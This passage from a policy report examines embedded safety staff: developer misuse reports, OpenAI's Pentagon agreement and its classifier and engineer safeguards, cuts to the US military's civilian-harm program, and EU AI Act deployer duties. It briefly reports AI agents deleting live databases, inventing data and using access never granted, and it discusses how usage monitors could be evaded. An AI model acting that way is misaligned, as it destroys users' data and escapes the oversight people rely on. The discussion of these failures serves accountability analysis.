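Developers choose which of the cases they catch to describe. Anthropic writes that the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. Anthropic separately counted 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its rules on cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026, and only a small part of that activity appears in its case studies. OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks by October 2025. It then published *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* in February 2026 and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* in August 2026, besides reporting the scam and influence cases above.

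A developer gets good publicity from catching foreign spies, but not from disclosing an operation it missed for two years. Outsiders usually can't check either kind of claim because they don't have the account data. When Bengio and colleagues describe growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks, they too cite security analyses by AI companies.

Deployers have even less reason to publish. Customers may leave a bank or hospital if they learn that its AI agent deleted their records, and its lawyers will worry about lawsuits. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane were each in charge of the work and probably didn't need anyone's permission to write about it. Lemkin and Crane were also angry at a supplier.

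Deployers appear to have many more failures than they describe in public. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker, though Cyera sells data security products and benefits from making the problem look large. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding by CrowdStrike, another security company, that attackers inserted malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organizations in 2025.

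Williams and Scurrell also cite the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. These totals can't show whether AI is becoming less safe, because AI use and press interest in its failures both grew over the same period.

Incidents that nobody has noticed are missing from every source. This makes the known lags look too short, since the problems that have gone unnoticed the longest aren't in the table yet.

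### How many organizations monitor their AI

The Gradient Flow figures mentioned earlier suggest that many failures could go unnoticed, since under half of all organizations and 9% of small firms actively monitor their AI systems for accuracy, misuse and drift (a gradual change in performance). Active monitoring can mean anything from a person reading a daily sample of outputs to a dashboard that nobody opens, so the share of organizations that would catch a failure with no obvious signs is probably lower.

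A rough calculation shows how this could distort the public record. The monitoring rates in it roughly follow the survey, and the other numbers are invented. Suppose 1,000 organizations each have a quiet fault like the referral agent's. If half of them monitor, 60% of those recognize the fault, and 2% of those publish an account, the public would hear of six cases. If all 1,000 were small firms and only 9% monitored, it would hear of about one. But if 1,000 organizations each had a live database deleted, all of them would notice, and if 2% published, the public would hear of 20 cases. Deletions would dominate the news even if quiet faults were just as common.

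### Would a specialist have noticed sooner?

The three deployers that lost data probably would not have hired an embedded specialist. Lemkin was running an experiment, Grigorev was working late at night with only an agent for help, and PocketOS is a startup. Any claim about what a specialist would have changed is therefore conjecture, though some claims have more support than others.

A specialist at Replit's customer could have detected the incident at most a day sooner. The better opportunity came in the first week, when the agent invented data. Someone trained in how agents fail might have noticed this and cut off the agent's access to the live database, knowing that a written order to stop making changes wouldn't prevent it from making them. This is a guess, since Lemkin saw the same signs and carried on. It's more certain that a specialist could have found the rollback feature, because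 it was in the quick-start guide.

Grigorev noticed the deletion within minutes, so embedded safety staff could not have noticed it much sooner. A second person who read the list of systems before the agent deleted them would probably have spotted the course database. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command by hand, which supports this. But the deletion happened at about 11 PM on a Thursday, when a staff specialist would probably have been at home.

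Nobody at PocketOS could have intervened in nine seconds. But if the problem began when someone created a token with access to the whole account, it had lasted more than ten minutes, and a routine check of stored tokens might have found it. Any good security engineer could run that check. Training in AI failures would help only if it made someone more likely to expect an agent to use a token it had never been given, which is plausible but untested.

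The stolen key is the case that could most plausibly have been detected sooner, because the misuse went on for about three weeks. A specialist at the company that owned the key could have compared the key's daily use with the company's own work. If the criminals doubled the usual number of requests, a daily check might have caught them on the first or second day. If they added 1%, the total would have looked normal, and the specialist would have had to examine where the requests came from or what they contained. Anthropic doesn't say how heavily the criminals used the key, or whether its owner could see those details.

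## AI company engineers inside the US military

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to place engineers with the US military to support the use of its models on classified networks. The company listed these engineers among its safeguards against misuse, which makes this the clearest public case of a developer presenting embedded staff as a safety measure. Most public information about the arrangement comes from OpenAI's announcements and heavily redacted contract documents. These describe the engineers' intended role, but nobody has published an account of their actual work.

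### How the agreement came about

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototype AI tools for the armed forces. OpenAI's agreement is an "other transaction agreement", a contract outside the usual federal purchasing rules. GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* reports that the Pentagon initially committed only $1.9 million to it. Such agreements are exempt from disclosure on the government's public spending website, according to Jack Poulson, which helps explain why outsiders know so little about them.

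*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes how the arrangement broke down for Anthropic. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose Claude models were already running on classified networks, insisted on limits against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted it was rushed.

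### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, lists three purposes for which the military may not use OpenAI's technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

The contract language in the same post is looser. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says later changes to those laws and policies won't weaken the limits, because the contract refers to the versions in force at signing. On March 2, after public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance. The Pentagon also confirmed that its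 intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

To enforce the limits, OpenAI runs the model only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. It also controls what it calls the safety stack, which includes programs called classifiers that flag forbidden uses. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the limits. For extra assurance, engineers with security clearances will help the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop".

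OpenAI doesn't define "in the loop". The researchers might read flagged prompts every day, or they might answer an engineer's questions once a month. OpenAI also says they will help improve the systems over time, which sounds more like development than inspection. Neither group clearly counts as embedded safety staff, because the engineers who work with the customer have the stated job of helping it use the product, and the researchers with safety training may work only from OpenAI's offices.

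### What the contract papers show

In September 2026 the news site The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, OpenAI's contract amendment of February 27 provides for engineers to help government employees set up and use the AI system. The engineers can go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations in regions such as the Middle East.

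| Topic | OpenAI's announcement | Released contract papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The engineers' job | Helping the government, with safety researchers "in the loop" | Helping government employees set up and use the system |
| Where they work | Not stated | Warfighting support settings, including combatant commands |
| Oversight | OpenAI runs classifiers and can check its limits independently | A section called "System Oversight", wholly redacted |
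| Changes to the model | No "guardrails off" models | A section on testing and refining "Mission Models", with its text redacted |

The two accounts are compatible, because an engineer who helps an officer use the model will see some of what the officer does with it and could report a problem. But the duties visible in the papers are those a forward-deployed engineer would have at any customer. Any duty to look for misuse, or right to halt a use, would most naturally appear in the oversight section, though that section might equally leave all oversight to the military.

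None of the papers released for xAI and Google has an oversight section. But OpenAI's oversight section is in an agreement for classified networks, and the government had not yet released xAI's and Google's agreements for those networks, so this doesn't show that their oversight is weaker.

The 2025 agreements with all four companies also cover an exchange of information. The companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats, and their engineers and policy experts were to run simulated scenarios with the Pentagon. Someone who has attended such a briefing would be more likely to recognize a suspicious request than a colleague at headquarters who sees only its text.

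### The dispute over refusals

AI models normally refuse some requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, declines to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. One of the released papers, a version of OpenAI's contract labeled P00003, calls for models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a dispute over whether OpenAI agreed to this.

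The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government both signed off on version P00003 on February 6. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document with the disputed phrase was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and days later wrote that the document was not the final version. OpenAI says that it rejected the phrase and that the Pentagon removed it before signing. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

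OpenAI's account is plausible, since an agency can easily file an early draft under the final version's number. But neither side gave The Intercept the final text, which would settle the matter. The government redacted all the text under the same heading in the February 27 agreement.

The wording matters for embedded staff because a refusal stops a request before it does harm, while an engineer may learn of the request only afterwards. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also have a milder meaning, since a model that refused every question about explosives would be useless to a bomb disposal team. Either way, a model that refuses less leaves more for the classifiers and engineers to catch.

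### How much misuse the safeguards must catch

Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, defended the deal in a personal essay, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. Barak would have preferred OpenAI to work on science, healthcare and education before anything related to weapons or spying. But the contract lets OpenAI build its own safety systems and put its own engineers in place. Barak argues that these safeguards don't have to be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, because it happens on a mass scale.

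An example with invented numbers shows why this could work. Suppose a military office uses the model to profile 100,000 Americans, with one request per person, and the classifiers recognize only one such request in 1,000. They would still flag about 100 requests, and would almost certainly flag at least one. But the same classifiers would have only one chance in 1,000 of catching a single request that leads to an unlawful strike. The argument is therefore much stronger for surveillance than for targeting. Barak treats targeting separately, and writes that OpenAI must not expand into helping people select targets without very extensive testing.

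Even for surveillance, the flags have to distinguish forbidden uses from permitted ones. Profiling an American from purchased location data can look just like profiling a foreign suspect. If the classifiers also flag one in 1,000 lawful requests, 100,000 lawful requests produce about 100 flags too, and no one could tell from the totals which kind of use occurred. The office could also ask the model once for a program that does the profiling, then run it on 100,000 people without using the model again, so OpenAI would see only a single request to write code.

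An engineer on site could help with both problems, because they may know whose data is involved and what the program is for. But the engineer also has to know what counts as a violation. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, notes that the published terms don't define mass domestic surveillance. The ban on "intentional" surveillance may also not cover Americans whose data the military expects to collect while looking for someone else. For example, US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of the users were Americans, the purchase covered nearly a million of them. An engineer who saw a model sorting through such data could not be sure whether to report it.

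Laperruque also asks how anyone will enforce the exclusion of intelligence agencies. Their staff may sit on joint task forces with people who have access, or may ask another office to run a task for them. An engineer at a combatant command might notice this, but only by learning who asked for the work.

Barak thinks it is too soon to know whether the safeguards will be enough, and considers it essential that OpenAI deploy gradually, starting with the least risky and most familiar uses. A gradual rollout would also give the engineers time to learn what normal use looks like before they have to recognize abuse.

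### What the customer can withhold

Critics of the deal doubt that the military would let the engineers see a forbidden use. Officers decide which projects an engineer hears about, and a security clearance does not entitle its holder to see everything classified at that level. If the agreement includes zero data retention, OpenAI's other staff would have no records to search either. OpenAI's announcement gives no retention period for prompts and outputs.

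Barak has answered that these problems are real but that OpenAI already faces them with biological and hacking misuse. Anyone conducting mass surveillance would also have to get around the safeguards repeatedly without anyone noticing. A secret is harder to keep as a project grows. If hundreds of people use a tool every day, the engineer who maintains it may discover its purpose from a complaint that it is slow, much as staff in the Kenyan clinics learned how clinicians really used their software. A small project with a few trusted users would be much easier to hide.

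Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, one of the harsher critiques, grants that the engineers arguably give OpenAI more visibility than Anthropic would have had. Its objections are mostly about OpenAI's ability to act on what it sees: the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it could find ways around the safeguards of every AI system it tested, and OpenAI might give in if the Pentagon asked it to remove a guardrail.

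The contract may not support a refusal. Tillipman asks which term would prevail if OpenAI's safety systems blocked a lawful use. Hegseth's January memo calls for models free from company policies "that may limit lawful military applications", which suggests the Pentagon would favor allowing the use. Altman has told OpenAI's employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". The Pentagon has a serious argument, since a commander can't safely plan an operation around a system that a company might switch off halfway through.

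OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. But Tillipman notes that the forbidden use would already have happened by then. The military also might not give up a system it depends on. Officials reportedly planned to use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before they had a replacement.

The Pentagon can also change suppliers. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and five others agreed to deploy their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use". If an OpenAI engineer's objection led the company to block a project, the Pentagon might continue it on a competitor's model, where the engineer could no longer see it.

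The engineer also has a vendor employee's usual reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon added another by showing AI companies that an open conflict could get them labeled a supply-chain risk, even though a federal judge overturned Anthropic's label months later. OpenAI hasn't said whether engineers who report a violation get any reward or protection.

### Who should judge the risks

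Under the 2025 agreements, the developers give the Pentagon "risk forecasting", meaning predictions of how their own products might cause trouble. Khlaaf told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest, an objection that would apply even if the engineers saw everything. In Khlaaf's view, the companies' forecasts have offered little evidence and favor risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. Khlaaf thinks independent assessment would serve the public better.

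Shutting the developer out altogether would exclude the party that knows the most about the model's faults. An outsider could instead recheck the developer's conclusions, as engineering colleges rechecked auditors' work in Gujarat. The outsider would need a security clearance and access to the classified system, and should not depend on OpenAI or the command for pay.

Giving OpenAI's engineers stop authority wouldn't satisfy Khlaaf either, because Khlaaf also believes that states, not private companies, should set limits on warfare. The Pentagon also objects to a company veto, but Khlaaf wants much stronger outside checks in its place.

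OpenAI's later statements describe a smaller role for the company than its February announcement suggested. In its July 2026 principles for national security work, OpenAI calls itself "not the right institution to oversee government use of AI" and accepts that its visibility may be limited in highly sensitive settings. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), published in August, promises public oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and product credits. Those bodies, not OpenAI, would keep control of the evidence and findings from the tools they test.

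This doesn't strictly contradict the claim that OpenAI can "independently verify" its limits, since a company can check how a customer uses its product without overseeing the government as a whole. But neither document mentions the embedded engineers. For high-risk uses, the July principles call for government officials with the authority, expertise and access to oversee the technology, backed where necessary by tools such as audit logs and misuse classifiers. OpenAI may now rely less on its engineers as a safeguard, or it may have left them out because the documents cover many governments.

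The July principles could also make the engineers' task harder. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applies them to the existing Pentagon work and repeats the three limits from February. But the principles do not rule out targeting. They require people to make informed decisions about matters such as the type of target, the area and the duration, but not to decide on every action the system takes. An engineer can recognize a breach of a flat ban fairly easily, but judging whether officers have set tight enough limits on a targeting system takes military and legal knowledge that few software engineers have.

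### What Anthropic knew about Claude's use

Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer's leaders may know little about how the military uses its models. The military ran Claude on classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know what role Claude had played in a February strike on an Iranian school (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). An initial military inquiry had found that US forces were likely responsible for the strike (Pamuk and Singh, 2026, *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault*).

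Employees with clearances might have had information that they could not share with Amodei, so his answer doesn't prove that nobody at Anthropic knew. He also said that the use had not broken Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. He could say that about the system in general without knowing what Claude had done in this case. Under a policy that requires only a person's approval for a strike, the developer doesn't have to find out whether the model had given that person bad information.

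An engineer on site would not necessarily have done better. According to Stan, the US military used the platform that runs Claude to strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds. That is too fast for an engineer to check each target. The engineer could have helped more beforehand, by testing how often the system relied on outdated information, or afterwards, by tracing a sample of its recommendations.

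### Growth and new hires

The US military and its allies have since begun using more of OpenAI's products. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work at the end of August after months of security testing. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators built and deployed their own AI agents with OpenAI's help during an exercise in November. Agents that soldiers build themselves are harder for engineers to track than a few tools the engineers installed. DefenseScoop reports that staff deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the Pentagon's shared platform for unclassified work, which offers models from several companies, in its first five months.

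OpenAI has also hired senior people from the Pentagon. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, reports that Dan Driscoll joined in November to advise on national security. A professor of information technology told Fortune that the hire could raise conflicts of interest. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security strategic initiatives, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

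Neither report suggests that Driscoll or Zier did anything improper, and people who know the Pentagon may be better at spotting a use that breaks the terms. But an officer who hopes to follow them to OpenAI has a reason not to complain that its engineers missed something.

### What remains unpublished

As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon appears to have published:

- how many engineers and safety researchers work on the classified deployment, and at which commands
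- whether they can read prompts, outputs and logs, and how long anyone keeps those records
- whether looking for misuse is part of their job, and who receives their findings
- whether they can halt a use themselves or have to ask an officer
- whether they have ever reported a violation or stopped a use
- the text of the "System Oversight" section

The Pentagon has good reason to keep some of this secret, such as which commands the engineers work at. But an adversary would learn very little from a yearly count of engineers, reports and halted uses. If there were no reports, outsiders still couldn't tell whether the military had kept to the limits or the engineers had missed violations. Oversight officials could test whether the engineers catch violations by planting a forbidden request at a command, much as the proposed hospital trial would plant faults.

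## Civilian-harm staff inside US military commands

A military command can also have its own specialists instead of relying on an AI company's engineers. British commands did this in the Second World War, when they took on small groups of scientists to study their operations and advise the officers, who made the decisions. This was called operational research. The physicist Patrick Blackett, who led several of these groups, wanted the scientists at headquarters because the records of past attacks were there and busy officers had little time to analyze them. Scientists who stayed in their laboratories tended to design new weapons, but a command could often gain more by using its existing ones better. At Coastal Command, for example, scientists found that aircrews were setting depth charges to explode too deep to damage a submarine that had just begun to dive.

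Blackett's scientists helped commanders do what they already wanted to do, such as sink submarines. The civilian-harm specialists the US military placed in its commands 80 years later had a more awkward job, because they sometimes had to tell a commander that a target might be a mistake.

### Before and after a strike

The Pentagon adopted its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response program in August 2022, a year after a US missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine relatives, seven of them children. ProPublica reports that the first teams went to Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, to Africa Command, and to the Joint Special Operations Command, whose team had three people. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a hub near the Pentagon, trained staff and lent expertise to the commands. More than 160 people had been hired by the end of 2024, according to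 *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, a Just Security article by a staff member of the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict.

Before a strike, some specialists mapped where people lived and moved and which services they depended on. They were also supposed to help update the no-strike list, which names places such as schools and hospitals that forces must not attack. Others served on red teams, which look for reasons a plan might be wrong. For example, analysts who expect to find a militant in a video may treat ordinary behavior, such as loading boxes into a car, as confirmation, so a red team considers what else the video could show.

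After a strike, assessment staff collected reports of harm, worked out what had happened and passed the lessons on to trainers. Wes Bryant, who was chief of harm assessments at the center, told Senate aides that the special operations commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, had ordered reviews of strikes that went wrong and used the findings to change practice.

Nobody seems to have published how often the specialists challenged a target or how often a commander then changed the plan. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in 2024 that the Pentagon set performance goals for the program and measure its effect. The Pentagon did not agree, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog. It is therefore impossible to say how many lives the program saved. Comparing civilian deaths before and after the later cuts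 wouldn't isolate the program's effect, because the Trump administration also launched many more strikes, allowed more kinds of target and let lower-ranking officers approve them.

### The commanders' poll

In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the heads of 11 commands what to do with the program. ProPublica's *Top commanders told Hegseth not to cut civilian protection program, poll showed*, published in August 2026, describes the three options: cut 65% of the staff and keep the program running, keep only a small office in Washington, or close the program. Nine commanders chose the 65% cut. The other two, who oversee nuclear weapons and cyber operations, rejected all three and asked to keep the full program.

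Managers often defend their staff against cuts, so the poll doesn't prove that the program worked. But the specialists were there partly to question the commanders' plans, and Hegseth was offering the commanders an easy way to get rid of them. Central Command's leaders wrote that the program had made their strikes more precise and that cutting it would increase the risk of hitting the wrong target. The commanders may also have liked the specialists because they rarely raised objections, and outsiders can't rule this out without a record of the targets the specialists challenged.

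Hegseth cut the program much further than the commanders had asked. It had shrunk from a little under 200 people to around two dozen, some of them part-time, by the time the United States attacked Iran in February 2026.

Accounts of the cut at Central Command conflict. According to a memo that ProPublica reviewed, a full team was 16 people, and the command said it needed at least nine to function. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Mark Kelly asked Admiral Brad Cooper, who now leads the command, whether the team had gone from ten to one. Cooper said yes, according to the transcript in *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*, from Kelly's office. The figures for the center come from its unreleased annual report, which a source shared with The Intercept for *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*.

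| Staff | Before the cuts | After | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole program | A little under 200 | About two dozen | ProPublica |
| Central Command | 16 | 1 | ProPublica |
| Central Command | 10 | 1 | Office of Senator Kelly |
| Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 | The Intercept |

One possible explanation is that Central Command had filled ten of its 16 posts, but none of the accounts says so. The figure of one may also be too low for the war itself, because ProPublica reported in March that the command had refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. In an April letter, a group of senators asked Hegseth how many specialists were working there and when they had started (Office of Senator Luján, 2026).

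### What the inspector general found

The inspector general's report of May 2026 describes a program that was making progress but was behind schedule even before the cuts. The 2022 plan divided 11 objectives into 133 actions, due by September 2025. In February 2025 the inspector general rated six or seven of the objectives as mostly complete (the report gives both numbers), though an objective could get that rating with just over half of its actions in good shape. At least 14 parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people. Only three of ten commands had shown that their war plans took civilians' surroundings into account, and those three did so only partly. The Army was building a database of civilian harm, but people who tested it found it unusable.

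That same month, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army's leadership each sent Hegseth proposals to shrink or close the center. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but much of the program had stopped anyway. The Army halted all its work on civilian harm, including the database and red-team training. An official at one command said the command had given up most of its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. Another said their command didn't want to spend money on a program that might soon change.

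The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon might be breaking its policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the department was complying because it had named a senior official for civilian casualties and the center still had full-time staff. The inspector general answered that the law gives both the official and the center specific work to do. The same problem arose at the hospitals that had an infection-control program but too few nurses to run it.

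Bryant told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Bryant had lost a job in the cuts and has campaigned against them since. But the inspector general's staff did have limited access. Colby's office refused to let them observe the program's steering committee meetings or use the software that tracked the program's progress. Their own jobs were not secure either, since the administration had dismissed the previous inspector general during the evaluation.

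### The case that the program was redundant

The Army's leadership told Hegseth in February 2025 that the program duplicated work the military was already doing. The laws of war require commanders to take precautions to protect civilians, and commands already had lawyers, intelligence analysts and targeting procedures for this. Critics add that another layer of review could make commanders hesitate when they need to act quickly.

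This argument would be stronger if the Pentagon had kept its other safeguards, but Hegseth also fired the military's top lawyers, whom he has called "roadblocks". The Joint Staff, which advises Hegseth on operations across all the services, disagreed with the Army. The Army may have seen more of the program's cost than its benefit, because it hosted the center while the Navy and Air Force carried out most of the administration's air campaigns.

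Cooper offered a different defense, telling the Senate that protecting civilians had become part of the command's culture and that "dozens, if not hundreds" of people were involved. He said the nine specialists who left the team were still working in other roles. If so, Central Command may have kept more of their expertise than the figure of one suggests. Spreading specialists through the staff might help, since they would hear about plans earlier. But people with other duties tend to be busy with them in a crisis, as the reactor advisers were.

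One check on Cooper's claim is how the command handled reports of harm. At the same hearing, another senator asked Cooper whether his command had examined public accounts of almost 40 attacks on Iranian schools and medical sites. He said it had not, according to Just Security. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend on the reports and that only one, at a school in the city of Minab, matched a US strike. The command could evidently find people to do the work, but it had left some of the reports for weeks until a senator asked. The Center for Civilians in Conflict argues that a weekend's review falls short of the department's own procedures.

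Southern Command, which covers Latin America, had no way of dealing with reports of civilian casualties. The monitoring group Airwars learned this when it tried to send the command evidence of casualties after the United States attacked Venezuela in January 2026. The Pentagon told Airwars to send the evidence to the center, which was down to nine people.

### AI tools for civilian assessments

While it was losing staff, the center was developing an AI assistant that helps officers analyze data about civilians in an area. According to the center's annual report, the assistant cut assessment time by 97% in an Army exercise. Several Army units have asked for it. The center also worked on a tool in Palantir's Maven system to give commands a fuller picture of civilian life. A defense official described that tool to The Intercept as a "better layer of protection". The Pentagon hasn't said that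 these tools were meant to replace the specialists.

Cutting an assessment from 100 hours to three could let a small team screen every target instead of a sample. But The Intercept's account of the report gives no accuracy figure. If the assistant relies on an old record that lists a school as a barracks, its assessment will be wrong. Someone has to check its sources and compare its past assessments with what turned out to be in the buildings. The harm database could have supplied some of those comparisons, but the Army had stopped funding it.

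### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of the base, but maps had marked the site as a school since at least 2013.

Early accounts of the Minab school strike blame outdated intelligence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report that military investigators had reached this view by March. CNN later reported, in a story carried by KEYT, that the failures behind the strike went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three anonymous sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting software contained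 repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, and that staff bypassed the warnings for "expediency". Independent investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, but the Pentagon had not released them by late August.

Former members of the program say it could have made a difference in Iran. They told ProPublica that its staff would have started mapping civilian sites months before the war and would have checked the no-strike list. The staff were hired to find errors such as an outdated record of a school, and they might have had time to find that one. If a specialist needed half an hour to check each of the first day's 1,000 targets against recent maps and images, the whole list would take 500 hours. That is about 31 hours each for a team of 16, or more than 12 weeks of full-time work for one person.

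However, no published evidence shows that the missing staff would have prevented the strike. If the bad record was several years old, it went uncorrected in 2024, when the program was close to full strength. Nobody outside the inquiry knows whether the school was on the no-strike list or whether any specialist reviewed the target. If staff were already ignoring warnings in the software, they might have ignored a specialist too. The PINCER pharmacists achieved more than computer feedback alone, but they had 12 weeks and were not working in wartime.

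The investigators could answer much of this by publishing when someone last checked the record, who saw the warnings, and whether anyone with civilian-harm training was on the team that prepared the target. The senators' April letter also asked whether AI had helped choose the target.

### The proposed revival

In April 2026 Colby sent Hegseth a new proposal to rebuild the program with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of its former size. This is roughly the option that nine commanders had chosen a year earlier. Every regional command could have civilian-harm staff again, and the center would move from the Army to the Joint Staff. Several officials told ProPublica that the same commanders supported the plan, and one official said the program would be "dead" without the commanders.

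According to ProPublica, Colby's memo justifies the 70 posts by the need to investigate harm, report to Congress and pay victims, all of which happen after a strike. A revived program could do these jobs well and still have too few people to question the choice of targets beforehand.

ProPublica reported in late August that the Pentagon was considering the plan, and there seems to have been no public decision since. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States sent no delegation to a September NATO meeting on protecting civilians, although it had helped found the group that met. Colby has said that a wider review of civilian-harm policy will finish by the end of 2026.

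### Posts that leaders can abolish

The commanders wanted to keep the specialists who checked their plans, but their support wasn't enough to keep them. A hospital's AI specialist could likewise lose the post when a new chief executive arrives, even with the support of every clinic. Reporting to the board wouldn't help if the board wanted to eliminate the post. Rules against punishing people for what they report may not help either, because leaders can remove a whole team in a budget cut without mentioning its findings.

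A program may decline before leaders decide its future. Once the 2025 proposals were known, people stopped hiring, spending and holding meetings, and the program shrank while Hegseth's decision was still pending. A hospital reviewing its specialist's post should say publicly that the work continues until the review ends.

Better records would have made the program harder to call redundant. Suppose a command could show that its specialists had questioned 200 targets in a year, that commanders had dropped 15 of them, and that nine of those later proved to be civilian sites. A secretary who wanted to close the program would have to explain how the military would catch similar mistakes without it. Such records might not have persuaded Hegseth, who objected to what he considered excessive restraint on the use of force. They might have helped in Congress, which gave the program $11.6 million for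 2026 after the Pentagon had tried to cut its funding. The Pentagon had once estimated that the program needed $72.8 million.

Deep cuts can also be harder to see than abolition. Central Command had said it needed nine specialists to function, so the one who remained could not usefully do even part of the job, but leaders could still say that the post existed. A hospital could guard against this by making the AI system's permissions depend on having staff to check it. For example, if the specialist's post were empty for more than a month, the referral agent would go back to drafting bookings, and a nurse would have to approve each one. The board could still change that rule, but the outpatient manager would notice the longer waiting times at once and have a reason to ask for a replacement.

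## What laws and contracts let embedded staff see, stop and publish

The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists lost most of their posts even though federal law requires the department to have a policy on civilian harm. An AI safety specialist at a hospital has even less law to rely on. The European Union has set duties for organizations that use AI, but the main ones don't apply until December 2027. The new US state laws on advanced AI are aimed at developers. For now, what a specialist may see, stop or publish depends mostly on contracts and the employer's goodwill. The most detailed published terms cover outside evaluators who work on site at Anthropic and OpenAI.

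### Deployers' duties under the EU's AI Act

Article 26 of the AI Act covers deployers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. The deployer has to:

- follow the instructions of the provider, meaning the company that put the system on the market
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
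- monitor the system, and keep any logs under its control for at least six months
- suspend use and promptly inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions
- report any serious incident immediately, to the provider first and then to the authorities

These duties are much like those in a job description for embedded safety staff, but they fall on the organization. Another article requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the overseer can override an output or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control. The hospital decides whether the overseer may press the button without asking the outpatient manager. It could plausibly comply by letting nurses overrule individual urgency grades while an executive decides whether to suspend the referral agent.

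The duty to notify the provider would help stop hospitals from keeping embarrassing faults to themselves. The duty to suspend begins when the hospital has reason to suspect a risk, so it could discourage written warnings in the same way as liability that depends on what people knew. The duty to monitor limits this effect, because a hospital that avoids looking for risks is also breaking the law.

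These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027, as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act. The date for high-risk AI built into regulated products is August 2, 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidance before the requirements began.

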